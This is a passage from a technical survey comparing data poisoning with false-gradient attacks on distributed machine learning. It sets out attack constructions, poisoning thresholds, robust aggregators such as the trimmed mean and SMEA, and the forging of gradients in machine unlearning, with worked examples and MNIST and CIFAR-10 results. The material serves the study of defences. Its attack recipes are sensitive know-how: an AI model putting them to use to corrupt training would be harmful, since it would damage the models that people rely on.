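To turn the attack into data, they first computed the false local model from the limiting gradient. They then used this model to label images for which it gives all ten labels nearly equal probability. These images lie close to the borders between the classes, so their labels provide a lot of information about where the borders are. To make each one, they took a random image, moved it to the nearest point where the ten probabilities are equal, and added a little noise. Labelling unmodified random images would also have worked in principle, but might have taken a great many of them.

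With 2,000 such images against 60,000 honest ones, the minimum moved to the target and the global model relabelled the digits as the attacker wanted. The poisoning ratio was 3.3%, or α ≈ 0.032. The attacker accounted for one in eleven users, or about 9%.

In practice, the attack would take more than 2,000 images. Each poisoned image came with a list of ten probabilities instead of a single label. An attacker limited to ordinary labels would have to submit each image several times with different labels. Many of the images also had pixel values outside the permitted range. When Farhadkhani and colleagues forced the values back into range, the attack took about 100,000 images, even though it faced only two honest users. That is more images than all ten honest users had together in the main test.

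Training on the poisoned data was also slow, so the researchers started it near where they expected the minimum to be. The experiment therefore confirms that the poison moves the minimum as the theory predicts, but it is weaker evidence that a normal training run would reach that minimum in a reasonable time.

### Changing the penalty

The squared penalty makes these attacks easy because its gradient grows with distance. A local model at 20 pulls four times as hard on a global model at 0 as a local model at 5 does, and the pull has no upper limit. If the penalty uses the unsquared distance instead, the pull never exceeds λ, however extreme the false model is, and the global model is the geometric median of the users' models.

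In the example with λ = 1, three honest users at 0 can resist a total pull of up to 3, and the attacker can pull with a strength of only 1. The global model stays at 0. With the smooth version of the penalty, an honest user's pull weakens near their own model, so the attacker gains a little. The global model settles where

3w / √(1 + w²) = 1

which gives w ≈ 0.35. A false model at 20 or at 20 million can't push it any further.

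The equivalence theorem also holds for these penalties, so the two attackers are still equally powerful, but both can do much less harm. On MNIST, the counter-gradient attack failed when the plain distance replaced the squared distance. That test alone does not show that the defence is safe because, as Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, the attack is not the best possible one against this kind of penalty. If the attack converges without reaching its target under the smooth penalty, it ends by sending a gradient of the maximum length that pulls w straight towards the target. An attacker might do slightly better by pulling in another direction.

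### What no algorithm can guarantee

Theorists had already proved limits on how well any algorithm can resist gradient attacks when honest users differ. Farhadkhani and colleagues carried two of these limits over to data poisoning. Suppose f of n users are attackers, and each honest user submits a large dataset labelled with their preferred model. A good algorithm should return a global model close to the average of the honest users' preferred models. Its error can reasonably depend on how much those users disagree, so the guarantee takes the form

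error² ≤ C² · D² + ε

where D is the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models, and ε can be as small as desired if the honest datasets are large enough.

No algorithm can give such a guarantee for any C when at least half the users are attackers. Suppose half the users submit data labelled with the model −1 and the other half with the model 1. Either half could be the honest one. The honest users would agree with each other, so D would be zero. The algorithm would then have to return nearly −1 in one case and nearly 1 in the other, which is impossible because it receives the same data in both.

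The other limit is that C must be at least f/(n − f). Suppose two of ten users are attackers, and eight datasets come from the model 0 and two from the model 1. If the attackers supplied the two datasets from model 1, the honest users all agree on 0 and the algorithm must return 0. If the attackers are instead two of the eight, the honest users are six at 0 and two at 1, with an average of 0.25. The algorithm receives the same datasets in both cases, so it returns 0 here too, which is wrong by a quarter of the honest users' disagreement. With one attacker among 100 users, C must be at least 0.01, and with 33 attackers it must be at least 0.49.

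An honest user could have submitted any of the datasets in these arguments. The attackers don't need extreme examples or false gradients, because a genuine minority might hold the same views. The limits therefore apply to every algorithm, including those with robust aggregators. The second limit stops mattering when all honest users want the same model, because D is then zero.

### Where the equivalence stops

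The theorem lets the poisoner supply any number of examples, of any size. Both attackers control one account in n, but the poisoner may end up supplying most of the data. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is never longer than its input. If inputs have length at most 1, a poisoner needs at least 30 examples to hold a false model in place against a pull of 30, and at least 10,000 against a pull of 10,000. A limit on the number of examples per account would therefore restrict a poisoner but not a gradient attacker. Lu and colleagues found that a poisoner with a fixed share of the examples can't reach a given logistic regression model if that share is below a certain threshold.

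Deep neural networks don't meet two of the theorem's conditions, because their losses are not convex and learning is generally not locally PAC*. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every output the same. Data labelled by a network therefore can't determine its parameters, so the attacker can't count on training to recover a particular false model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, accordingly classify the 2022 attack as working "so far only in convex settings".

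The theory applies to a network if training changes only its last layer. Developers often take a trained network, freeze the earlier layers, and fit a new last layer to their own data. The frozen layers turn each image into a vector, and the last layer performs ordinary linear regression or classification on these vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues tried this with ten honest users and VGG 13-BN, an image network already trained on CIFAR-10. The counter-gradient attack again shifted every label by one.

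Their poisoned data for this test were vectors for the last layer, not images, and they acknowledge that this is not quite data poisoning. A real attacker would have to find an image that the frozen layers turn into the required vector. They suggest that generative networks could produce such images in some applications, and cite work that partly reconstructs images from the internal vectors of certain networks.

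The theorem also assumes that the server adds up the gradients it receives. If the server took their median instead in the example with three honest users, neither attacker could move the model from w = 0, because the honest gradients there are all 0 and the median is 0 whatever the fourth user sends. When honest users disagree, attackers can still influence a robust aggregator to some extent, and the 2022 theorem doesn't show whether a poisoner can influence it as much as a gradient attacker can. Farhadkhani and colleagues studied that question in 2024.

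## When the server uses a robust aggregator

A gradient attacker can send vectors of any length in any direction, but this freedom is worth less when the server discards vectors that lie far from the rest. In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues asked whether it is then harder to defend against false gradients than against poisoned data. They proved that for a large class of problems it is not, at least up to constant factors. Against either attacker, the best possible guarantee on the final loss is of order

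(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

where f of the n workers are corrupt, ζ describes how much the honest workers' data differ, and μ describes the shape of the loss.

### What ζ and μ measure

ζ² is an upper limit on the average squared distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average. Suppose six honest workers have the gradient 0 and two have the gradient 4. The average is 1, and the average squared distance is (6 × 1 + 2 × 9)/8 = 3, so ζ² must be at least 3. If all honest workers draw their data from the same source, ζ is zero and so is the guaranteed error, given enough training steps.

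μ comes from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the loss to be steep wherever it is far above its minimum:

‖∇Q(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ (Q(θ) − Q*)

Here Q is the average loss of the honest workers, ∇Q is its gradient and Q* is its minimum. If μ is 1 and the loss is 2 above its minimum, the gradient has length at least 2. The loss ½(θ − 3)² satisfies the condition with μ = 1.

The PL condition explains the form of the guarantee. A good robust aggregator estimates the average honest gradient with a squared error of order (f/n)ζ². Training can stall only where the squared norm of the honest gradient is no larger than this error, and the PL condition then limits the loss above the minimum to about (f/n)ζ²/(2μ). When μ is small, the loss is flat, so a small error in the gradient can keep the loss far above its minimum.

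Some non-convex losses satisfy the PL condition, such as θ² + 3 sin²θ, whose curve has ripples but has zero slope only at its minimum. Neural networks generally don't satisfy it, because their gradient can be zero at parameters that don't minimize the loss. For example, the smallest two-layer network has the loss ½(θ² − 1)² when its parameters both equal θ. At θ = 0 the slope is zero but the loss is ½ above its minimum, so the condition would require 0 ≥ μ, which no positive μ satisfies.

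Larger networks have the same problem. If two neurons in a layer have identical incoming and outgoing weights, gradient descent keeps them identical, and training can stop at the best result for a network with one neuron fewer. Very wide networks can satisfy a version of the condition near their initial weights, but the theorem requires it everywhere. Farhadkhani and colleagues believe their conclusion holds for a larger class of losses but have not proved it.

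### Why the two guarantees match

The proof that poisoners can always cause this much error again relies on a genuine minority looking the same as a group of attackers. Suppose the loss is ½(θ − x)², and two of ten workers are corrupt. Eight workers have only 0s as data, and two have only 4s. The honest loss is lowest at θ = 0 if the two with 4s are the poisoners, and at θ = 1 if the poisoners are among the eight. The server can't tell which, so its best choice is θ = ½, which leaves an excess loss of 0.125 either way.

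For the other half of the proof, Farhadkhani and colleagues analysed a particular defence against gradient attackers. It combines worker momentum with a trimmed mean that drops the f largest and f smallest values for each parameter. After enough steps, the excess loss is at most

(9/2) · λζ²/μ, where λ = (6f/(n − 2f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))

If f stays below some fixed fraction of n that is less than half, λ is of order f/n and the two bounds match.

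The constants differ greatly, though. With ten workers, two attackers, ζ² = 3 and μ = 1, the upper bound on the excess loss from gradient attackers is 36, almost 300 times the 0.125 that poisoners can force. In the example, when six honest workers have 0s and two have 4s, the worst any attacker can do against the trimmed mean is bring θ to 0, for an excess loss of only ½. A poisoner can do this too, by submitting 0s. But the theorem doesn't show that the two kinds of attacker can do equal harm on every problem.

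Poisoners can also slow training down. If σ² is the variance of the gradients from a worker's individual examples, then getting within ε of the unavoidable error takes a number of steps of order

((1 + f)/n) · σ²/(με) + (L/μ) · log(Q₀/ε)

where Q₀ is the initial excess loss and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change. With 100 workers, nine poisoners make the first term ten times as large as it would be with none. The analysed defence needs more steps than this against gradient attackers, because its first term contains an extra factor of L/μ. The speeds therefore match only when L/μ is bounded. Farhadkhani and colleagues conjecture that the extra factor is unavoidable for PL losses in general.

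They also considered poison spread across all the workers. If b of every worker's m examples are corrupt, the unavoidable error grows by a term of order (b/m)(σ²/μ). For the same share of corrupt data, concentrating the poison in a few workers therefore does more harm if ζ² is much larger than σ², and spreading it out does more harm if ζ² is much smaller. The result also covers training on a single pooled dataset (n = 1 and f = 0).

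### Generalization and uniform stability

Experiments had repeatedly found lower accuracy on unseen data under gradient attacks than under poisoning. Part of this gap may come from researchers using weak poisoning attacks, such as flipping labels, but Boudou and colleagues proved that gradient attackers can also do inherently more harm, even when the loss is convex.

A model's excess loss on new data has two parts. The optimization error is how far its training loss is above the lowest possible training loss. The generalization error is its loss on new data minus its training loss.

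To bound the generalization error, they used uniform stability. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if replacing one honest training example never raises the expected loss on any example by more than ε, whatever the original data and the replacement. The generalization error is then at most ε, because a model that barely depends on any single training example should do about as well on new examples from the same source as on its training examples.

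The analysis uses an aggregator called SMEA, short for "smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging". For every possible group of n − f gradients, the server measures the variance along the direction in which the group varies most. It then averages the group for which this variance is smallest. If the model has only one parameter, this is the group with the lowest variance. Multi-Krum instead scores each vector separately. SMEA has an optimal guarantee for the optimization error, but trying every group is impractical for large systems. There are 3,003 groups for 15 workers, five of them attackers, and about 17 trillion for 100 workers, ten of them attackers.

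Suppose the loss is convex and smooth, no example's gradient is longer than C, and each worker has m examples. Boudou and colleagues proved that under fixed poisoning, T steps of size γ are ε-uniformly stable with

ε = 2γC²T · ( f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m) )

The attackers cause the first term, and the second is present even without them. The researchers also constructed an example showing that this rate is the best possible up to a constant.

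When gradient attackers make up at least a third of the workers, their contribution is at least of order √(f/(n − 2f)) instead of f/(n − f). The ratio of the two rates is

(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f))

With 15 workers, this is 10/√25 = 2 for five attackers and 8/√7 ≈ 3 for seven. With 101 workers and 50 attackers, it is about 7. These figures leave out the constants in the bounds.

### How one example can redirect training

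Both constructions use a model with one parameter θ and the loss zθ, where z is an example between −1 and 1. The gradient is z, whatever θ is. Suppose there are 15 workers with one example each, and five of the workers are corrupt.

In the poisoning construction, five honest workers hold 0, five honest workers hold 0.9, and five poisoners hold −1. The server averages the ten values with the lowest variance. The 0s and 0.9s have a variance of about 0.20, and the 0s and −1s have a variance of 0.25, so the server picks the honest workers and gets an average of 0.45. If one honest 0 is replaced with −1, the lowest-variance group becomes the four remaining 0s and the six −1s, and the average is −0.6. Changing one example moves the output by 1.05 but the honest average by only 0.1. The theorem limits any fixed poisoner to 1.2 here.

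In the gradient construction, five honest workers send 1 and five send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The attackers all send 2. Their messages and the honest 1s form a group with a variance of only 0.25, so the server picks this group and outputs its average, 1.5. If one honest worker sends 0 instead of 1, the attackers, who see every message, switch to a very large number. The server then discards their messages and outputs the honest average of −0.1, so the output moves by 1.6.

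The attackers can move the output further by switching the sign of the value they send. If they send 2.99 at first and −2.88 after the example changes, the server picks their value each time. The output moves from about 2 to −1.94, a change of 3.9, which is more than three times the limit for a fixed poisoner.

Part of this difference arises because gradient attackers can react. Boudou and colleagues compare them only with poisoners who commit to a dataset in advance. An adaptive poisoner who could see the honest messages would submit 1 at first and −1 after the change. The server would then average ten 1s in one case and ten −1s in the other, so its output would change by 2. In this example, reacting raises an attacker's limit from 1.2 to at least 2, and sending vectors longer than any real gradient raises it to 3.9.

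Instability can cause errors on new data, but it doesn't always. Boudou and colleagues constructed a case where it does, in which one honest worker's only example is equally likely to be 0 or −1 and all other honest data are fixed. The generalization error is then exactly the instability divided by 4(n − f), or one fortieth of the instability with ten honest workers. The ratio between the two attackers stays the same, but the errors are small.

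A simulation of this case used 15 workers, one to seven attackers, and five training steps. The error under poisoning closely matched the theoretical limit. The error under gradient attacks was considerably higher for every number of attackers, even when they made up less than a third of the workers. Because the simulation used the one-parameter loss from the proof, it confirms the calculation but does not show how large the gap would be in ordinary training.

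### Fewer than a third of the workers

Gradient attackers achieve the faster rate only if they can push out all the honest workers on one side. Ten attackers among 100 workers can't do this. Suppose 45 honest workers send 1 and 45 send −1. The server keeps 90 vectors, so any group that includes all the attackers must also include at least 35 honest workers from each side. That mix already has a high variance, and if the attackers send more than about 1.25, the server keeps the 90 honest vectors instead. The attackers can therefore move the average from 0 to at most 0.25.

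These attackers can move the output by about 0.5 by changing sides when one example changes. If each worker has many examples, a fixed poisoner can move the output by at most about 0.22. An adaptive poisoner who switches from 1 to −1 can move it by 0.44, so in this example most of the gradient attackers' advantage comes from reacting to the honest messages.

It is not known whether gradient attackers' advantage grows beyond a constant factor when f is less than n/3. Boudou and colleagues proved that these attackers' contribution to instability is at least of order f/(n − 2f), which is within a factor of two of the poisoning rate, and at most of order √(f/(n − f)). With one attacker among 100 workers, these expressions are about 0.01 and 0.1. Boudou and colleagues conjecture that the lower rate is correct for gradient descent with SMEA. If so, gradient attackers have at most a constant-factor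 advantage at the small shares of workers that most real attackers could hope to control.

### Smooth non-convex losses

For smooth non-convex losses, Boudou and colleagues give only upper bounds on instability. These apply to stochastic gradient descent when the loss is bounded and the step size at step t is at most c/(Lt), for some constant c. The bound is again higher for gradient attackers than for poisoners, but the ratio between their terms is raised to the power 1/(c + 1), so with c = 1 a factor of 3 shrinks to about 1.7.

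The appendix's upper bound is higher for gradient attackers, which suggests that the gap may extend to neural networks. This doesn't prove that they can do more harm, because no one has shown that either attacker can reach its bound. There is no comparable result for full gradient descent. Even without attackers, it has no useful uniform-stability guarantee on non-convex losses, because a changed example affects every step.

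### Why both results can hold

The 2024 equivalence and the generalization gap concern different errors. The optimization error depends on how far attackers can turn each step away from the honest gradient, and in the worst case poisoners can turn it about as far as gradient attackers can. The proof of the upper bound allows corrupt vectors that aren't real gradients, yet the bound has the same order as the damage poisoners can do. Requiring real gradients could therefore improve the bound by at most a constant factor.

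Stability depends on how much the results of two nearly identical training runs differ. A poisoned example contributes a real gradient, which is never longer than C and is similar in both runs if their parameters are similar. A gradient attacker can instead send completely different vectors in the two runs.

The two papers also make different assumptions about data. In the main theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues, honest workers draw a new example at every step, so the loss in the theorem is the loss on new data. Boudou and colleagues accept that the two kinds of attack do comparable harm in that setting. In their own setting, workers collect a fixed dataset first and reuse it, as most real training does, so the model can fit quirks of individual examples.

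They object more strongly to the 2022 equivalence theorem. It covers only servers that combine gradients without a robust aggregator, and such servers have no guarantee on the optimization error when some workers are corrupt. The equivalence is then not very interesting, because both attackers can do unlimited damage. The objection is right about the server's aggregation rule, but the two attackers are also equal under the 2022 paper's other penalties, which limit the damage either can do.

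### When the plain mean is safer

A robust aggregator can itself worsen the bound on instability. Boudou and colleagues note that poisoners add nothing to this bound under plain averaging. Under SMEA, they add a term f/(n − f), because SMEA can suddenly swap one group of workers for another. Boudou and colleagues still don't recommend averaging, since arbitrary poisoned data can make its optimization error unbounded.

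If attackers can change only labels, the damage may be limited even without a robust aggregator. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. In softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to several classes, an example's gradient is at most twice as long as its input, whatever the label, so a false label can't produce an enormous gradient.

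Let δ be the fraction of workers with poisoned labels, and let A be the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average. The poisoned workers can shift the plain mean by at most δA. Peng and colleagues proved that, with the plain mean, the average squared length of the honest gradient during training falls to order δ²A². They also proved that no method treating all workers alike can guarantee better than order δ² · min(A², ξ²), where ξ is the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average.

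When honest workers have very different data, A is at most of order ξ, and no method beats the plain mean by more than a constant factor. The corresponding bound for the trimmed mean is of order δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)². Constants aside, this is 25 times the plain mean's bound when 40% of the workers are poisoned. These results do not require a convex loss or the PL condition. However, they concern the length of the gradient, so they do not guarantee a low loss in a neural network.

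The robust aggregators do badly here because they treat unusual honest workers as attackers. If only one worker has pictures of the digit 7, its gradient will be far from the others, and discarding it removes the information the model needs to recognise 7s. Peng and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training a small neural network on MNIST with ten workers. The one poisoned worker changed each label b to 9 − b with a chosen probability. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Centred clipping limits how far each vector can pull the result, FABA repeatedly removes the vector furthest from the average, and LFighter looks for clusters of gradients from flipped labels.

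| Differences between workers' data | Labels flipped by the poisoned worker | Plain mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| Large | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| Extreme | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| Extreme | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

With extreme differences, the trimmed mean scored more than 14 percentage points below the plain mean even when no labels were false. When the differences were large but not extreme, however, FABA and LFighter identified the poisoned worker well enough to beat the plain mean by 11 points.

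The plain mean also did best on CIFAR-10 when each worker had images of only one class, both against fixed label flips and against an adaptive attack that gave each image the label with the lowest probability under the current model. All the methods did worse than training without an attack, which is unsurprising because the poisoned worker had the only examples of its class.

The plain mean can therefore be the better choice for an operator who expects only false labels and very uneven data, but it would be disastrous against a gradient attacker. Proofs of honest computation could rule out false gradients. Even then, a poisoner who can choose the inputs as well as the labels can lengthen the gradients by submitting larger inputs, unless the feasible set excludes them.

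## Which gradients and models poisoned data can produce

The main image classifier that Bouaziz and colleagues attacked has 1.6 million parameters, so a gradient attacker chooses 1.6 million numbers. A poisoner chooses only an image and a label, and the training process computes the gradient from them. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, because it has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each.

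Bouaziz and colleagues describe three sets of gradients, each inside the next. The smallest contains the gradients of valid images, whose colour values are whole numbers from 0 to 255. The next contains the gradients of inputs with any colour values, and the largest contains every vector. No simple formula describes the two smaller sets for a neural network, so a poisoner can't tell in advance whether any example has a given malicious gradient.

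### Why counting dimensions doesn't settle the matter

If the label is fixed, the gradients of all possible images form a surface with at most 3,072 dimensions in a space with 1.6 million. A random vector in that space almost certainly doesn't lie on the surface, just as a random point in a room is unlikely to lie on a given piece of string. So a single poisoned image can almost never exactly reproduce an arbitrary false gradient.

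But training averages gradients, and a poisoner may supply many images. Together, 521 images have as many adjustable numbers as the network has parameters, though this doesn't guarantee that their average gradient can equal every vector. In the one-parameter model with inputs and labels between 0 and 1, each example gives the poisoner two adjustable numbers for one parameter, but the average gradient of any number of permitted examples still can't exceed 0.5 when θ is 0.5.

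The count can also make the poisoner's task look harder than it is. A training step goes uphill if the average gradient has a negative dot product with the true gradient g. This is only one condition on 1.6 million numbers, and a vector can meet it without closely resembling −199g. The "a little is enough" attack specifies a value for every parameter, but a rough approximation of those values may still do damage.

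An attacker can make a training step approximate a chosen gradient without altering any examples. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that changes only the order in which training uses its data. The attacker controls each step by choosing which examples go into the batch. This can slow training, stop it, or teach the model behaviour that the dataset doesn't contain.

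### The form of a last-layer gradient

Some limits on a poisoner are easy to see in a classifier's last layer. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, φ. The last layer computes a score for each class from these features, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, p. Let y be the label, written as a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the last layer's weights is then an outer product:

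φ(p − y)ᵀ

This is a table in which the entry for feature i and class k is φᵢ(pₖ − yₖ). For example, suppose the features are (1, 2), the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the label is the second class. Then p − y is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1), and the gradient is

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 1.4 | −1.6 | 0.2 |

The second row is twice the first because the second feature is twice as large. The last layer in the network of Bouaziz and colleagues has 64 features and ten classes, so its table has 640 weight gradients. A gradient attacker can choose all 640 freely, but for a single example, 64 features and ten differences determine them all.

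Averaging several examples removes the proportionality between rows, but each row still sums to zero because the entries of p and the entries of y both sum to 1. A gradient attacker can break this rule but gains nothing by it. The extra freedom only raises or lowers the scores of all classes by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

A limit on the biases matters more. A bias is a number that the last layer adds to a class's score, and its gradient, pₖ − yₖ, always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose this gradient averages 0.1 over the clean data and α is 0.01. A gradient attacker can reverse the average to −0.1 by sending −19.9. The lowest value a poisoner can contribute is −1, whatever the image, and this only reduces the average to 0.089. The gradients of the weights have no such fixed limit because they grow with the features, whose maximum size depends on the network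 and the feasible set.

### Exact and approximate matches

Research on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model, has examined exact matches more closely. A developer might need to do this when someone withdraws consent to the use of their data. Thudi and colleagues pointed out that a dishonest developer could keep the old model and forge its training record, replacing the unwanted examples with others that have nearly the same gradients. This differs from poisoning because the gradient being imitated came from real data, while a poisoner may have to imitate one that no data could produce.

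Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that two different examples with ordinary class labels never have the same gradient in a fully connected network, so one example can't be used to exactly forge another's gradient. This is mostly because the input can be recovered from the first layer's gradients. For any unit in that layer, the gradient of the weight on input xⱼ is xⱼ times the gradient of the unit's bias, so dividing the first by the second gives xⱼ, as long as at least one unit has a nonzero bias gradient. In linear regression without a bias, however, different examples can have exactly the same gradient. For example, (1, 2) and (2, 1) both have a gradient of −2 at θ = 0.

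Larger batches leave room for exact matches in networks too. Suliman and colleagues proved that infinitely many changes to a batch leave its average gradient the same if

d · b > d₁(d + b)

where d is the number of inputs per example, b is the batch size, and d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. The left side counts the numbers the forger can change. The right side counts sufficient conditions: each example must send the same signals to the d₁ units as before, which takes d₁b equations, and the first layer's gradient must stay the same, which takes another d₁d. For CIFAR-10 images and 100 hidden units, a batch of 104 is large enough.

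But most of these altered batches contain impossible pixel values. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a valid batch and conjecture that doing so may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

They also give a recipe for single-layer classifiers, which is to choose the errors p − y, solve for inputs that produce the required gradient, and then set the labels to fit. The same algebra works for a malicious gradient. With ten classes, nine examples could reproduce any last-layer weight gradient whose rows sum to zero. But the recipe generally requires labels such as 3.7 or −2, which an ordinary classification dataset doesn't allow.

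A forger needs such precision because an auditor can recompute each training step. When Suliman and colleagues replaced whole batches using existing forging methods, the errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the rounding differences between honest runs at standard precision. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other data can exactly reproduce a step, and those conditions held at every checkpoint tested.

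 A poisoner doesn't have to pass this kind of audit, so these failures say little about whether rough imitations can do harm.

Examples that closely imitate a given gradient are still rare among all possible inputs. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, bounded the volume of the set of examples whose gradient lies within ε of a given one. Under mild conditions, the bound shrinks like ε^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of inputs and r depends on the model. For linear regression, r is 2, so with 3,072 inputs, halving ε divides the bound by 2¹⁵³⁵. A poisoner who tried random images would never find a close match, which is why practical attacks use gradients to search. Dixit and colleagues argue that the matching examples would be unusual enough for statistical tests to detect.

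Whether small mismatches matter over a whole training run depends on the loss. For a strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount, Dixit and colleagues give conditions under which the final parameters differ by less than the first error in the gradient. In the experiments in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, however, small errors grew during training and led to noticeably different models. An adaptive poisoner, unlike a fixed one, can allow for this drift by computing a new target gradient from the current parameters at each step.

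### Where training can come to rest

A poisoner who can't copy a false gradient may still be able to produce the same final model. To make a target w reachable, the poison has to cancel the clean gradient there. In terms of the poisoning ratio, it needs the average gradient

g_poison(w) = −g_clean(w) / ε_d

Let G be the set of all average gradients that permitted poison can have at w. By Theorem 1 of Lu and colleagues, w is reachable exactly when the vector on the right lies in G. This follows directly from the definition, but it reduces a question about training to one about the shape of G.

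The required vector gets shorter as the poisoning ratio rises, and it is as long as the clean gradient when half the data is poisoned. G is convex because mixing two poisoned datasets in different proportions can produce any weighted average of their gradients. It also contains the clean gradient, because a poisoner may submit ordinary data. A target reachable at one ratio is therefore reachable at every higher ratio. If G doesn't contain zero, no amount of poisoned data can cancel the clean gradient.

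### Least squares and logistic regression

Suppose every clean example has the input 1 and the label 1, and the attacker wants a linear regression model with w = −0.25. At that w, each clean example has a gradient of −1.25. If there is one poisoned example for every 100 clean ones, the poisoned example must have a gradient of 125 to cancel theirs, as x = 1, y = −125.25 does. With a tenth as much poison, the attacker can use a label about ten times as large. Lu and colleagues show that in least-squares regression with unrestricted data and any number of parameters, an attacker can reach every target at any poisoning ratio above zero.

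The result depends on the labels being unrestricted. If labels must lie between −1 and 1, the largest positive gradient the attacker can produce at w = −0.25 is 1, using x = 2 and y = −1. The attacker then needs 1.25 poisoned examples for every clean one.

Logistic regression restricts labels by design, since each one is either "yes" or "no". Suppose the clean examples all have the input 1 and the label "yes", and the target is again w = −0.25, which classifies them all as "no". Their gradient at the target is −0.56. The poisoner can oppose it with examples labelled "no", but their gradients are limited:

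| Input of the poisoned example | Gradient at the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 5.1 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.13 |

A larger input at first makes the gradient longer. But the target model already classifies these examples as the attacker wants, and it becomes more certain as the input grows. As it nears certainty, the gradient of the logistic loss shrinks toward zero. The gradient is longest at an input of about 5.1, where the attacker needs 0.56/1.11, or about 0.5, poisoned examples for each clean one.

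The general formula comes from the same trade-off. Let x̃ be x for an example labelled "yes" and −x for one labelled "no". The number t = w · x̃ is then positive if w classifies the example correctly. The example's gradient is −x̃/(1 + eᵗ), and its dot product with w is

−t / (1 + eᵗ)

This is never below about −0.28, a minimum it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. Averages can't go lower either. At a reachable target, the clean and poisoned dot products have to cancel, so w · g_clean can't exceed 0.28ε_d. The threshold is therefore

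τ = max(w · g_clean / 0.28, 0)

In the example, w · g_clean is −0.25 × −0.56 = 0.14, so τ is about 0.5. With 1,000 clean examples, the attacker needs about 500 poisoned ones, a third of all the data. A gradient attacker with 1% of the contributions could hold the model at the same target by sending a gradient of 56.

Lu and colleagues proved that a ratio above τ is also sufficient if inputs can take any value. The poisoner can place every poisoned input along the clean gradient and scale each one so that t is 1.28. If w · g_clean is negative, any amount of poison is enough.

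In tests on a small two-input dataset, with many target models that classify every example wrongly, poisoning lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% once the ratio reached τ, as the formula predicted.

The choice of loss can make the limit much stricter. Lu and colleagues construct a smooth loss that is zero for every correctly classified example. At any target, the gradients of misclassified examples have a positive dot product with w and all other gradients are zero, so poisoned examples can't cancel the clean gradient. A target that misclassifies even one clean example is therefore unreachable unless the attacker replaces all the data. But the loss isn't practical, because a model with all its parameters at zero also minimises it.

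### A threshold for parameters is not a threshold for harm

The threshold applies to one particular set of parameters, and an attacker who wants wrong answers can often choose an easier target. In the logistic case, the model w = −0.054 also classifies every clean example as "no", though with less confidence, and its threshold is about 0.1 instead of 0.5. As w approaches zero from below, the threshold also approaches zero, while accuracy stays at zero.

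However, the poisoned inputs have to grow. For w = −0.054, the best poisoned input is about 24, while every clean input is 1. If the feasible set limits inputs to between −1 and 1, the attacker needs more poisoned examples than clean ones to produce any negative w, even one close to zero. For this classifier, the limit on inputs protects accuracy much better than the threshold does.

The threshold doesn't contradict the 2022 equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues, because a poisoner who can add unlimited examples can raise the poisoning ratio above any finite threshold. In the bound that Suya and colleagues prove for their attack, the number of poisoned examples needed grows with the target model's extra loss on the clean data. Gradient attacks and data poisoning can therefore be equally powerful when the poisoner has unlimited data, yet differ greatly when the poisoned share is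 fixed at 1%.

### Neural networks

With more than two classes, a single example can have a more negative dot product with the parameters, so the proven threshold is lower. For ten classes, Lu and colleagues replace 0.28 with about 1.10, so a dot product of 0.14 gives a threshold of only 0.13. They still used the two-class constant in their experiments because it predicted the results better. The higher threshold it gives is a useful estimate for ten classes but not a proven limit.

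The ten-class threshold also applies to neural networks if the last layer's features replace the inputs. It is then necessary but no longer sufficient, because the poisoner can't choose features directly and has to find images that produce them. Those images also have to cancel the gradients of all the earlier layers, which the threshold doesn't cover.

Cancelling the clean gradient in the last layer may also require several different poisoned examples. Each example contributes a table with proportional rows, which has rank one, while the clean gradient for ten classes can have rank nine. Cancelling it may therefore take at least nine different examples. A fixed poisoner with hundreds of images can easily supply them, but an adaptive poisoner with one example per batch can't cancel such a gradient in a single step.

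The limit on bias gradients rules out some targets at low ratios. Suppose the attacker wants a network that labels every clean CIFAR-10 image "aeroplane" with near certainty. One clean image in ten is an aeroplane, so the average bias gradient for that class is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Each poisoned image can lower the total gradient by at most 1, so the attacker needs at least 45,000 of them to cancel the gradient from 50,000 clean images. A network that gives every class a probability of 10% is just as useless, but its average bias gradients on the clean data are already zero.

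### Why training may not arrive

Setting every weight and bias to zero gives a network of this second kind. If it uses the common ReLU units, which output zero when their input is zero, all its features are zero, and so are the gradients of the last layer's weights. The earlier layers get no gradient either, because it would have to pass back through those zero weights. The network is therefore reachable without any poison, but ordinary training, which starts from random non-zero weights, doesn't end there.

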